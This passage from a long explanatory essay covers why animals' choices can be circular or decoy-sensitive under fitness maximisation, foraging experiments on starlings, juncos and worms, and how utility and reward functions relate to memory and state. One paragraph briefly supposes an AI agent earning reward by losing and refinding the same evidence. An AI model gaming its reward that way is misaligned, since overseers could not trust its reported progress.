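- the coin flip over the roots (0.75 against 0.72, because the roots insure it against losing)
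- the roots over the sure unit (0.72 against 0.7)

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that an animal following the best possible strategy can violate transitivity for this kind of reason. In their account, an option the animal doesn't choose now can still affect its future prospects, and may serve as insurance against a run of bad luck. The result depends on the options remaining available. If the animal knew that each offer was its last, the roots would be worth nothing to it once it had turned them down, and its preferences would no longer be circular.

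Trimmer did the same for regularity in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity* (2013). In the paper's two models, as described in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes et al., 2016), a predator decides which herd of prey to attack. A herd that the predator never attacks can still affect which of the others it should choose. Trimmer also found that violating regularity can be optimal under a wider range of conditions when options may disappear. In the roots example, however, a risk that the fallback will disappear weakens the case for gambling, so the effect of impermanence depends on which options may disappear.

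### Circular choices without any change in reserves

The result in the example with the roots depends largely on reserves, because they make losing the coin flip so serious. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) leaves reserves out. Its animal only maximises its average rate of food gain, as in the prey-choice rule, but its choices can still violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This happens because a food that is here now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon come back.

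An invented example shows how. A shorebird earns 1 unit of food per second on average, so each second of eating costs it 1 unit. It occasionally comes across some of these three animals together:

| Food | Energy | Eating time (seconds) | Net gain | How long it stays if the bird ignores it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Crab | 13 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Snail | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

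If the bird finds a shrimp and a crab, it can catch only one, and it should take the crab (a net gain of 3 against 2). If it finds a crab and a snail, it should take the snail (4 against 3), because the crab will escape while it eats the snail, and a wave will wash the snail away while it eats the crab. But if it finds a shrimp and a snail, it should take the shrimp first, because the snail will still be there 2 seconds later and the two together give a net gain of 6.

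The bird takes the crab over the shrimp, the shrimp over the snail, and the snail over the crab. If it finds all three, it should take the shrimp first, although it would never take the shrimp if the snail were missing. These choices don't depend on hunger or luck.

A food that is out of sight can have the same effect. Suppose the bird finds only a shrimp and a crab, but a snail may wash up within the next 2 seconds. Only the shrimp leaves the bird free in time to catch the snail. The bird should take the shrimp if the chance of a snail is greater than one in four, because at exactly one in four the expected total from taking the shrimp, 2 + 4 × ¼, equals the 3 it would get from the crab.

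The University of Bristol's account of the research, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, gives a human parallel. A small property developer buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. House B may be a better buy than house A when only those two are for sale. But houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so a third house, C, can make A the best buy if A is a quick job and C will still be on the market after the developer sells A.

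Howes and colleagues note that this explanation works only if options may be unavailable later, which they accept is normal in the wild. If the shrimp, crab and snail all stayed where they were, the shorebird could eat them in any order for the same total gain. To rule out the explanation, an experimenter therefore has to control both what the animal gets from each choice and what it expects to happen afterwards. A laboratory animal whose food is always available may still follow a rule that suits places where food comes and goes.

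### Starlings and a third option

Experimenters have reported such violations in several species. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* lists honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds, whose choices between two options changed when a third was present. These reports came before the models, and many researchers took them as evidence that animals, like people, judge options by comparing them with the alternatives. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) distinguishes this comparative valuation from absolute valuation, in which an option's value depends only on its own properties.

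Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, which is that learning about a poor third option may leave an animal hungrier. They tested the idea on European starlings, which pecked coloured keys for food. Each key delivered a set amount after a set delay, and then all the keys stayed dark for 60 seconds:

| Option | Units of food | Delay (seconds) | Units per second of delay | Units per minute, including the 60-second gap |
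|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick reward | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The study tested how the birds would choose between the large reward and the quick one. The other two options were decoys, inferior options that might affect that choice. The two decoys are equally poor in food per second of delay, which is a good guide to what starlings prefer. But over a whole session, a bird that meets the slow decoy gets much more food than one that meets the small decoy.

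The first experiment had no decoys. Ten starlings chose between the large reward and the quick one, and in each block of trials they also received free food that matched what one decoy or the other would have provided. Most birds preferred the large reward, and the preference was stronger when the free food was scarce.

The second experiment added the decoys. The experimenters split twelve starlings into two groups of six and gave every bird 20 sessions with each decoy. In one group, the decoys had their natural effect on how much the birds ate. In the other, the experimenters gave extra food so that intake and total time were the same with either decoy.

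In the group without extra food, the birds tended to favour the large reward more when the small decoy was present (p ≈ 0.06). There was no detectable difference in the group with equal intake (p = 0.68).

The first group's choices also broke the formal rules in some comparisons. When the researchers compared two-option trials in one treatment with three-option trials in the other, the quick reward's share of choices rose with a decoy present, which violated regularity. But they found no violations when they compared two-option and three-option trials within the same treatment, where the birds had eaten equally well. So seeing the decoy at the moment of choice had no detectable effect, and the birds' choices seemed to depend instead on how much they had eaten while learning about it.

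Each group had only six birds, so this evidence is not decisive. The regularity violation was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers had predicted two such violations but found one. The decoys could also have had a real effect in the second group that was too small to detect. Other results support the hunger explanation, however. In the group without extra food, the preference for the large reward grew faster over a session when the small decoy was present (p = 0.006), as expected if a food deficit was building up. This difference did not appear in the group with equal intake.

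The direction of the effect also counts against comparative valuation. Under that theory, the slow decoy should make the large reward more attractive, because the large reward is the same size and arrives sooner. The decoy should also make the quick reward's advantage look smaller. The quick reward arrives 6 seconds sooner than the large one, which is the full range of delays when only those two are present but only 37.5% of the range once the decoy adds a 20-second delay. The starlings instead tended to favour the large reward more when the small decoy was present.

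Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that well-fed starlings care less about getting the larger reward because birds make more mistakes when mistakes matter less. If the value of reserves rose with their logarithm, a bird with 20 units that took 2 more instead of 5 would lose almost twice as much value as a bird with 40 that did the same. The well-fed birds also took longer to start pecking, so they may have been less attentive. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) fits this idea, reporting that a monkey that had eaten its fill sometimes made circular choices among foods and that hungrier monkeys were more consistent. Such circles can arise without a fallback food or vanishing prey, because an animal that hardly cares which food it gets will sometimes choose in a circle by accident.

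Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpreted two earlier experiments. In one, rufous hummingbirds choosing between two kinds of artificial flower preferred the richer kind more strongly after Bateson and colleagues added a third, poorer kind. The three flowers provided energy at about 92, 82 and 60 joules per second, and the birds visited the poorest about 20% of the time. If they divided their other visits evenly, the third flower cut their intake by roughly 6%, which would have left them slightly hungrier. It is unknown whether so small a difference could have changed their choices.

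The other experiment, by Waite, is harder to explain by hunger. One group of gray jays began with 25 choices between one raisin and three, and another group with 25 choices between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 cm inside a tube and three raisins 70 cm inside, where a bird is more exposed. The jays that had been offered only single raisins were more willing to go 70 cm in for three. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that these jays had collected only about 25 raisins, compared with about 62 for the other group, and so may have had more to gain from a large reward. But the extra raisins in Nevai and colleagues' later experiment had the opposite effect, and a difference of 37 raisins is tiny compared with a wild gray jay's hoard.

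### When the menu is a source of information

A third option may also tell the chooser something about the other two. Suppose that someone is choosing between fruits A and B and can't tell which is better, but can see that A is better than a third fruit, D, in every respect. If the three are random picks from the same crop, there are three equally likely rankings in which A beats D:

- A, B, D
- A, D, B
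- B, A, D

A beats B in two of the three cases, so D's appearance raises the chance that A is better from one half to two thirds. The chooser should therefore pick A, even though D is a fruit that nobody would eat.

Howes and colleagues develop this idea into a general account of why people's preferences shift when the available options change. People's estimates of what an option is worth contain errors, while simple comparisons, such as which of two prizes is larger, are more reliable. Someone who combines the two will choose better on average than someone who ignores the comparisons, but will also show the decoy effects that psychologists had classed as irrational. This explanation does not depend on the agent's reserves or on any chance that the third option will be useful later.

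Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, Evolution and Utility*, asked why natural selection would produce desires that depend on tempting options people don't choose. Their explanation is that people understand the world imperfectly, and desires that respond to the available options can partly make up for this.

*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the 2014 paper, also interprets McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's result as a response to the information in the menu. This is partly right, since they argue that the foods an animal can see now are a sign of what will be available soon. But a third option can matter even to an animal with nothing left to learn, such as the shorebird, which knows exactly how long each food will stay, or the animal with the roots, which knows its prospects in every state.

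The explanations lead to different predictions. If a decoy matters because it is informative, its effect should fade as the chooser gets to know the other options well, but should persist if the experimenter shows the decoy and then removes it for good. If an option matters as a fallback, its effect should disappear once the animal learns that it can't return to that option. The starlings had trained for a long time with every key, so they probably had little left to learn from a decoy. That may be one reason the decoy made no difference once intake was equal.

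### When there may be no benefit at all

Some violations may serve no purpose. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) describes how a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, chose between attractive odours. At certain doses, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. In another test, adding a third odour that attracted only about 10% of the worms reversed a two-to-one preference between the other two.

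Experiments on groups of animals can show circular preferences even if every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of the worms rank three odours A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The researchers checked for it and found that it did not explain the worms' choices.

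They attributed the circular preferences to the worms' sense of smell instead. One odour can weaken a sensory neuron's response to another without the reverse being true. A worm can therefore choose or reject an odour because of what it is paired with, regardless of what it signals about food. Recordings from the worms' sensory neurons and tests on mutants with defects in particular neurons supported this explanation. It doesn't require the circular preferences to be adaptive, but it doesn't rule that out, since evolution might have favoured the interference for some benefit outside the laboratory.

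The same species looks consistent when it chooses between real foods. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) varied both the quality and the amount of two kinds of bacteria, which the worms eat. This is a more demanding test than either-or choices, which don't involve amounts, because a consistent chooser must also prefer more food to less. The worms behaved as if they were maximising a utility function. The circular choices among odours may therefore reflect an artificial mixture of smells more than how these worms usually choose food.

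## Whether a single utility function can still describe the choices

The cases so far rule out fixed payoffs for immediate results, but biologists disagree about whether they also rule out utility theory. Trimmer concluded that the 2013 models of state-dependent behaviour undermine utility theory, because an option that an animal would never choose in its current state can still affect its decision. Houston and Rosenström argue that natural selection may have led foragers whose choices depend on risk to maximise expected utility, and they criticise researchers who call such choices irrational.

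Houston has written in support of both views. In 2014, McNamara and colleagues, including Houston and Trimmer, wrote that circular choices and the effects of irrelevant alternatives undermine rational choice theory. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because utility applies to different things in each.

### What counts as an outcome

The animal with the tough roots chose the sure unit over the coin flip, the coin flip over the roots, and the roots over the sure unit. If the outcomes are simply "sure unit", "coin flip" and "roots", no utility function fits, because numbers can't run in a circle. But each choice also gave the animal certain prospects for tomorrow, and those prospects have an ordinary order:

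| What the animal does today | Roots left to fall back on? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the coin flip | No | 0.6 |
| Takes the sure unit | Makes no difference | 0.7 |
| Eats the roots | No | 0.72 |
| Takes the coin flip | Yes | 0.75 |

The coin flip appears twice because it leads to different prospects with and without the roots. In all three choices, the animal took the option with the higher value. Trimmer is therefore right that no fixed utilities for the items on the menu can describe the animal's choices, but expected utility can still describe them, as Houston and Rosenström say.

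The same solution works in general. The modeller assigns utility to the agent's final state or, if what happens along the way also matters, to its whole history of situations and actions. An animal that breeds several times is an example of the second case. Backward induction then computes a value function from these fixed utilities, and its values change with the agent's state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an organism's terminal goal, surviving long enough to replicate, and instrumental goals such as regulating its temperature and acidity.

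Deciding how finely to divide outcomes is harder. In the Allais paradox, people choose between £2,400 for certain and a lottery with 100 numbered tickets that pays nothing on ticket 1, £2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and £2,400 on the rest. Most take the certain £2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500, and most people choose the chance of £2,500. This switch violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence condition, because both options changed in the same way.

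*Counterfactual Desirability* discusses the common explanation that getting nothing feels worse to someone who could have had £2,400 for certain. Suppose £2,500 is worth 1, £2,400 is worth 0.96 and nothing is worth 0. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.9636, which is higher than that of the certain £2,400, yet most people choose the £2,400. If getting nothing after turning down a certain £2,400 is worth −1 instead, the gamble's expected utility falls to 0.9536, below that of the certain £2,400. In the second choice neither option is certain, so the £2,500 gamble still has the higher expected utility, 0.33 against 0.3264. One utility function now fits both choices, but only if "nothing" counts as two different outcomes.

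In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting this move by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, and Maurice's preferences are consistent.

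Broome's rule requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, so we can no longer tell whether Maurice has made a mistake just by checking whether his preferences are consistent. Biologists have an easier test, which counts two outcomes as different if they lead to different expected numbers of descendants. An experimenter can check whether a fallback matters by removing it.

### The objection that a utility function can fit anything

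Suppose a bird always flies to the bush closest to a hawk. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it does so at each step and 0 to every other history, the bird maximises its expected utility. We can construct a utility function in the same way for a bird with any other habit. Maximising expected utility over whole histories therefore rules out no behaviour unless we restrict the utility function.

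One restriction is to let utility depend on only a few variables. Suppose it depends only on a bird's reserves at dusk. A bird with 3 units can take 1 more for certain or a coin flip between none and 2. Another bird, with 2 units, can take 2 more for certain or a coin flip between 1 and 3. Both birds end the day with either 4 units for certain or an even chance of 3 or 5, so they should make the same choice, whatever the shape of the utility function. If the first bird reliably takes the certain option and the second reliably takes the coin flip, utility must depend on another variable too.

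A utility function fitted to past choices can also predict new ones. The psychologist Sandeep Mishra objected that utility functions only describe the choices from which researchers derive them. In reply, Houston and Rosenström cite work on honeybees and monkeys in which researchers fitted a function to one set of choices and used it to predict choices in new situations. A function fitted to one history at a time could not make such predictions, because it contains no information about other histories.

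Another proposal is to require utility to be a sum of rewards, one for each step, but this alone doesn't rule out any fixed policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that we can reproduce any such policy with a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows it and −1 whenever it doesn't. The bird that flies towards hawks therefore maximises a sum of rewards too. The requirement does restrict how an agent ranks all its possible courses of action, but someone who sees only the action it chooses can't detect the restriction. To rule out behaviour like the bird's, we also have to require that the rewards depend on something simpler than "what the bird always does".

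We could instead describe the policy directly, without a utility function, which works well for simple habits. *Stentor*'s sequence of escapes is easier to describe as a list than as the pursuit of a goal, and the behaviour of a person who never lies is easier to describe as a rule. But a policy for one situation may be little help in predicting behaviour in another. If someone cuts down the steady bush, we can't use a bird's old policy to predict where it will feed, but we can still use its final payoff at dusk.

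Policies are also difficult to combine. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that wants a big cheese and one of two small ones. It walks to the big cheese by way of the blue one when it wants blue, and by way of the pink one when it wants pink. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To find a route that collects all three, we have to combine the goals and then plan again.

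A standard experiment can show whether a goal or a habit better describes an animal's behavior. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. If it keeps going there, a habit describes its behavior better.

### When a changing appetite can be exploited

The money pump, or Dutch book, is the usual argument that a trader can exploit any agent without a consistent utility function. An agent whose preferences change with hunger seems exploitable in this way. It pays a restaurant 10 for lunch every day at noon, and by the next noon it is as hungry as before and 10 poorer.

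But the agent also gets a meal each time round. If the meal is worth 15 to it, it gains 5. Some people might even pay 2 to get their appetite back at once for a second meal, and they would still gain 3. Whether this is sensible depends on whether they value the meals as much as they think, which we can't tell from the circle alone.

Now suppose someone eats all their meals at a canteen except on Friday, when it is closed, and keeps a jar of soup for that day. After lunch they would sell the soup for 1, and before dinner, when they are hungry, they would pay 5 to have it back. A trader who buys the jar each afternoon and sells it back each evening from Monday to Thursday makes 16, and the owner has the same jar on Friday. This is real exploitation, because the owner priced the soup by how hungry they were at the time of each trade, even though they were going to eat it later.

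The value function prevents this even though the owner's appetite still changes. The soup will be worth 5 on Friday, so its owner should refuse to sell it for less than 5 on Monday, however full they are. If the soup had a 90% chance of spoiling by Friday, it would be worth 0.5 on Monday. Selling it for 1 and paying 5 for a fresh jar on Friday would then make sense, even though the prices are the same. An agent is exploited if its trades leave it worse off overall than refusing them would have, by its own valuation of everything that follows.

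*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that work from images, considers an agent that gets a reward for each change from one level of progress to another. It proves that the rewards add up to zero around every closed loop if and only if each level has a fixed value and each reward is the new level's value minus the old one's. Under such a rule, if becoming full is worth 15, becoming hungry again must be worth −15, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. This is a good property for an agent that is supposed to gather evidence, because otherwise it could earn reward by losing the same piece of evidence and finding it again. But the rule is a bad fit for someone who enjoys meals, because it cancels the value of each meal when they get hungry again.

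Circular preferences can do harm even without a trader. An agent that prefers plan B to plan A, C to B, and A to C may keep changing its mind and never act. The hungry diner avoids this because their preferences don't change until they have eaten.

There are also agents that no trader can exploit and that still lack a single utility function. John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that the usual theorems overlook an agent's internal state, and that a committee can behave this way. Suppose two hikers move camp only if neither objects. One wants to be close to water and the other wants shelter:

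| Camp | Water | Shelter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

From C, both would agree to move to A. They would never move between A and B, because either move would leave one of them worse off. A single utility function for the pair would therefore have to give A and B the same value, and since A is better than C, B would have to be better than C too. But they would refuse to move from C to B, because B is further from water. No one can lead them through a series of moves that brings them back to their starting camp worse off, since they accept only moves that are good for both. Where they will go depends on where they are, so an observer who wants to predict their moves must include their current camp in the state.

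### What has to hold for rewards to add up

Backward induction in its usual form adds the reward from each step to the value of what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked out what this assumes about preferences. They start with an agent that ranks gambles over trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Such an agent has a utility for every trajectory, but the conditions don't require the utilities of different trajectories to be related. They then add one of three further conditions, each stronger than the last.

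Memorylessness means that the way the agent reached its current state doesn't affect how it ranks the gambles that lie ahead. If this holds, each step needs only two numbers, a reward r and a positive multiplier m:

utility of a step and everything after it = r + m × (utility of everything after it)

The agent can then choose optimally by looking only at its current state.

Additivity fixes every multiplier at 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. The agent's past then can't change which future is better or by how much. Suppose all the eggs in a good nest hatch but only half of those in a poor nest do, and the state doesn't record which nest a bird has built. Two eggs are better than one in either nest, so the bird's preferences are memoryless. But the second egg adds one chick in a good nest and half a chick in a poor one, so its preferences are not additive. A coin flip between two eggs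 in a good nest and one in a poor nest gives 1.25 chicks on average, while a coin flip between one egg in a good nest and two in a poor nest gives 1. An agent with additive preferences would be indifferent between these coin flips, because the chances of each nest and each number of eggs are the same in both.

Path-obliviousness means that only the start and end of a trajectory matter. The trajectory's utility is then a number for its last state minus a number for its first, which is the same form as the rewards that add up to zero around a loop. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, in contrast to diving and figure skating, where judges score the whole performance. The bird that has to reach dusk with 10 units of fat is another path-oblivious case.

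The stronger the condition, the fewer numbers a modeller needs. Take a model with 10 states and 2 actions, in which either action can lead from any state to any other or leave the agent where it is:

| Condition added | What the modeller specifies | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | A utility for every five-step trajectory from one starting state | 3,200,000 |
| Memorylessness | A reward and a multiplier for every possible step | 400 |
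| Additivity | A reward for every possible step | 200 |
| Path-obliviousness | A number for every state | 10 |

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask the same question about the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time. Their agent has preferences over histories of its own observations and actions, and they don't assume it can see the state of the world.

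"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" first shows that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are enough for rewards to describe an agent's choices if the reward may depend on the whole past. The reward for each step is then the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But an agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action requires a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

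If γ is always 1, the condition is additivity. If γ is a constant below 1, the agent discounts the future. A γ of 0 means nothing after that step counts, as at the end of a game. If γ could be any number from 0 upwards, the condition would be equivalent to memorylessness. The theorem therefore covers several kinds of goal that researchers had treated separately, and the agent's preferences determine which kind applies.

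The result also depends on how preferences between histories become preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that the agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. Under this assumption, the agent can't prefer one of two policies that differ only in situations it will never reach. Abel, who worked on both papers, and Ho call the assumption one natural view among others.

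### A preference that rewards cannot express until the state grows

Suppose a bird eats either seeds or insects in the morning and again in the afternoon, and does best on one meal of each. The afternoon reward has to be higher for whichever food the bird didn't eat in the morning. But the model's state records only the time of day, so it is the same in the afternoon whatever the bird ate earlier, and no rewards can meet this requirement. Multipliers don't help, because multiplying both afternoon rewards by the same positive number can't change which is larger.

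The modeller can fix this by adding the morning meal to the state, then giving a reward of 1 for insects after seeds or seeds after insects, and 0 for anything else. Bowling and colleagues trace a failure with the same structure to their fifth condition. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which also provides efficient algorithms for deciding whether rewards can express a given task and, if so, finding a suitable reward function. Other goals require a different kind of memory. Abel and Ho mention work on agents whose state includes a running total, so that they can aim to keep it within a certain range.

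In all these cases, someone has to think of the right variable. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives it from the preferences instead. The method starts with every possible history and merges two of them if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The agent values every plan for the future equally after either history.
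- The two histories still meet these conditions after any further step that is the same for both.

The result is the smallest memory that lets the agent evaluate its plans step by step, and Haskell proves that any other memory that works must contain at least as much information. If the bird has ten meals a day and only wants each one to differ from the one before, there are 512 possible histories before the final meal, but the method reduces them to two, according to whether the previous meal was seeds or insects. If every detail of the past matters to the agent, no histories can be merged and the memory is the whole history.

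Haskell also allows a more general kind of value than an expected sum. At each step, one rule reduces the uncertain future to a single number, and another combines that number with what the agent consumes now. The first rule can be an average, but it can also be more cautious, and its caution can depend on memory. In one example, an agent's confidence moves part of the way towards 1 after a good period and towards 0 after a bad one. If it moves halfway each time, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.8 after a good period and 0.3 after a bad one. The more confident the agent is, the less it worries that its probabilities may be wrong. Backward induction still finds the best policy, with confidence as an extra state variable. (The choices open to the agent must also depend only on the enlarged state, or the state has to grow again.)

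A changed choice may be hard to interpret even when the modeller has found the right memory. A bird that becomes bolder after a good morning may expect to find more food, or it may now care less about danger. Haskell gives further conditions under which the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. But the theory assumes that the agent can compare the same plan after two different pasts, and an experimenter can't offer an animal a choice between pasts.

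### What more memory cannot repair

Some goals conflict with expected utility even when the state includes the whole history. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize its average total minus a penalty for variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent must remember its first result to follow it.

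Adding that result to the state makes it possible to reward the right policy, but it doesn't make the agent's preferences consistent with expected utility. With a penalty of 3, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the agent prefers a certain 0 to a free chance of winning 1. This preference violates Independence, however much memory the state includes.

A goal with a separate limit can have the same problem. Suppose a bird wants as much food as possible while keeping its average chance of meeting a hawk at or below 5%. A safe patch provides 1 unit of food with no chance of meeting a hawk, and a rich patch provides 3 units with a 10% chance. The rich patch breaks the limit, so the bird prefers the safe one. But a coin flip between them provides an average of 2 units with a 5% chance of meeting a hawk, so the bird prefers the coin flip to either patch. Haskell's more general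 theory also excludes this preference, because it requires the value of a gamble to lie between the values of its worst and best results.

Subtracting a penalty for danger doesn't reproduce the effect of the limit. If each percentage point of danger subtracts 0.2 units of food from the score, the safe patch, the rich patch and the coin flip all score 1. With any other penalty, one of the patches scores higher than the coin flip.

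## How to test a state-dependent model on animals and people

Almost any past behaviour fits some utility function, so a good test of a state-dependent model is whether it predicts new choices. The energy budget rule makes an unusually clear prediction. If an experimenter offers an animal a steady option and a variable one, first when it can expect to meet its needs and then when it can't, the animal's preference should reverse.

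### The junco experiments

In 1980, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published one of the first tests, on seven small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos. The birds chose between a perch that always had the same number of seeds and one that sometimes had many and sometimes none. In the first part, the steady perch provided enough to meet a bird's energy needs for 24 hours, and all five juncos tested preferred it. In the second part, it did not provide enough, and the four juncos tested preferred the variable perch. Two birds took part in both parts, and both switched preference.

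Two birds is a small sample, but Caraco found the same switch in 1981 with a larger sample of dark-eyed juncos. *Risk-Sensitive Adaptive Tactics* (Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker, 1999) reports that the 1980 experiment also found an S-shaped utility function for the yellow-eyed juncos, the shape that the value of reserves should have before dusk.

A full reversal is much better evidence than a change in the strength of a preference, because hunger can also affect how carefully an animal chooses. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, six marmosets chose between two foods at a time from a set of five. Each monkey made 20 choices when sated, 20 when moderately fed and 20 when hungry. Among sets of three foods, choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) 15.8% of the time when the monkeys were sated and 5.4% when they were hungry. Guessing would give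 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three either-or choices are circular. The monkeys' preferences among the foods did not change detectably.

Suppose an animal chooses the variable option 80% of the time when hungry and 60% when well fed. It may have become more cautious, or it may care less which option it gets. Indifference can move a preference towards 50% but not past it, so it can't by itself explain the juncos' preference, which crossed 50%.

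### What a fair test needs

A test of risk preference must compare a gamble with a certain option that has the same average return. Some researchers have called chimpanzees risk-prone because they hunt for meat, and hunts often fail. Houston and Rosenström object that nobody has shown that chimpanzees prefer a gamble on meat to a guaranteed amount equal to the gamble's average.

The animal also has to know the averages. An animal that is free to avoid an option after a few bad results may never discover that it is as good as the other. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids all stoves. Experimenters therefore usually make sure the animal tries both options. Even then, the way the options are presented can affect the choice. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might or might not hide a reward, but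 risk-prone when the reward was certain to be under one of several cups, although the chance of finding it was the same.

Next, the experimenter has to change the animal's budget, which must include everything the animal will eat before its deadline. Suppose a bird needs 20 seeds by dusk and the steady option provides 16 in a one-hour session. If the bird knows it will get a full bowl afterwards, it isn't short of food and has no reason to gamble.

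Both the experimenter and the animal have to know the deadline. Winterhalder and colleagues point out that the consequences for a large mammal that finds no water are very different depending on whether it must wait six hours, six days or six weeks to choose again. Over a week, the value of oxygen is nearly a step, the value of water or food is a smooth S-curve, and the value of trace minerals is close to a straight line. Nightfall is a natural deadline for a small songbird. For other animals, the deadline may be the start of migration or of a lean season. An animal that can feed at any hour may have no deadline, in which case the energy budget rule makes no prediction about it.

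Finally, the experimenter should record the order of the choices and their results. Many studies report only the share of choices for each option, but quite different rules can produce similar shares.

### Ten studies out of thirty-five

The junco result did not hold in most other experiments. In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that had changed animals' energy budgets and offered them variable amounts of food. Houston and Rosenström report that the predicted switch appeared in only 10 of them.

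A fixed attitude to risk, unaffected by the budget, does not fit the evidence either. A 1996 review by Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals almost always preferred variable delays to fixed ones, but were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied. Since then, researchers have found risk-prone choices about amounts in pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins, macaques, Siberian jays and people. Attitudes also vary within a species. Breeding Siberian jays preferred the more variable option, while unrelated subordinates preferred the less variable one. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly gambled in laboratory tasks, but were risk-averse when they foraged in a large enclosure.

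Some of the 25 failures may count against the energy budget rule but not against state-dependence in general. The animal described earlier, with one threshold for survival and another for breeding, should take a moderate gamble when the average return is 8 units, play safe at 10 and gamble again at 12. Comparing averages of 8 and 10 would show the switch that the rule predicts, comparing 8 and 12 would show no switch, and comparing 10 and 12 would show the opposite switch.

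This also makes the two-threshold model harder to refute, because it can accommodate all three results. Houston and Rosenström suggest that a preference for intermediate variability, or two switches as conditions improve, would be strong evidence for the model. Detecting two switches requires at least three budgets.

### Staying after a win and switching after a loss

The order of an animal's choices is a stricter test of the energy budget rule. A loss leaves a gambling bird even further short of what it needs, so under the rule it should never switch to the steady option after losing.

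Many animals repeat a choice that paid off. Rats that choose a variable option and get the good result are very likely to choose it again, and macaques and people often follow a rule called win–stay, lose–shift, which also means abandoning a choice that didn't pay off. Researchers have reported the same pattern in bonobos but not in chimpanzees, although the results in that experiment differed in the type of food rather than the amount.

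The rule can greatly reduce the chance of survival for an animal with a deadline. In the earlier example, a bird that started with nothing needed 4 units within three periods, and each period it could take 1 unit for certain or flip a coin for 2. The best policy keeps it alive 62.5% of the time. If it instead starts with the coin flip, repeats it after a win, and takes the sure unit once after each loss, it survives only by winning the first two flips, which happens 25% of the time.

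But someone who recorded only totals could easily miss the difference. Over a long series of choices, an animal that follows this version of win–stay, lose–shift gambles two thirds of the time. Birds that follow the best policy in the four-unit example gamble once if they win the first flip and three times if they lose it, assuming that those that can no longer succeed keep gambling. That averages two gambles in three choices, which is also two thirds. For this reason, Houston and Rosenström recommend that researchers publish whole sequences.

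### When the laboratory misrepresents the animal's world

Win–stay, lose–shift makes sense if food comes in runs. Suppose the variable bush gives 4 units on every visit during a good spell and nothing during a bad one, and that each spell has a 90% chance of lasting until the next visit. After a win, the bush gives an average of 3.6 units on the next visit, and after a loss only 0.4. The steady bush gives 2, so the bird should stay after a win and leave after a loss. In most experiments, each result is independent of the one before, but the animal may still be following a rule that suits the places where it evolved.

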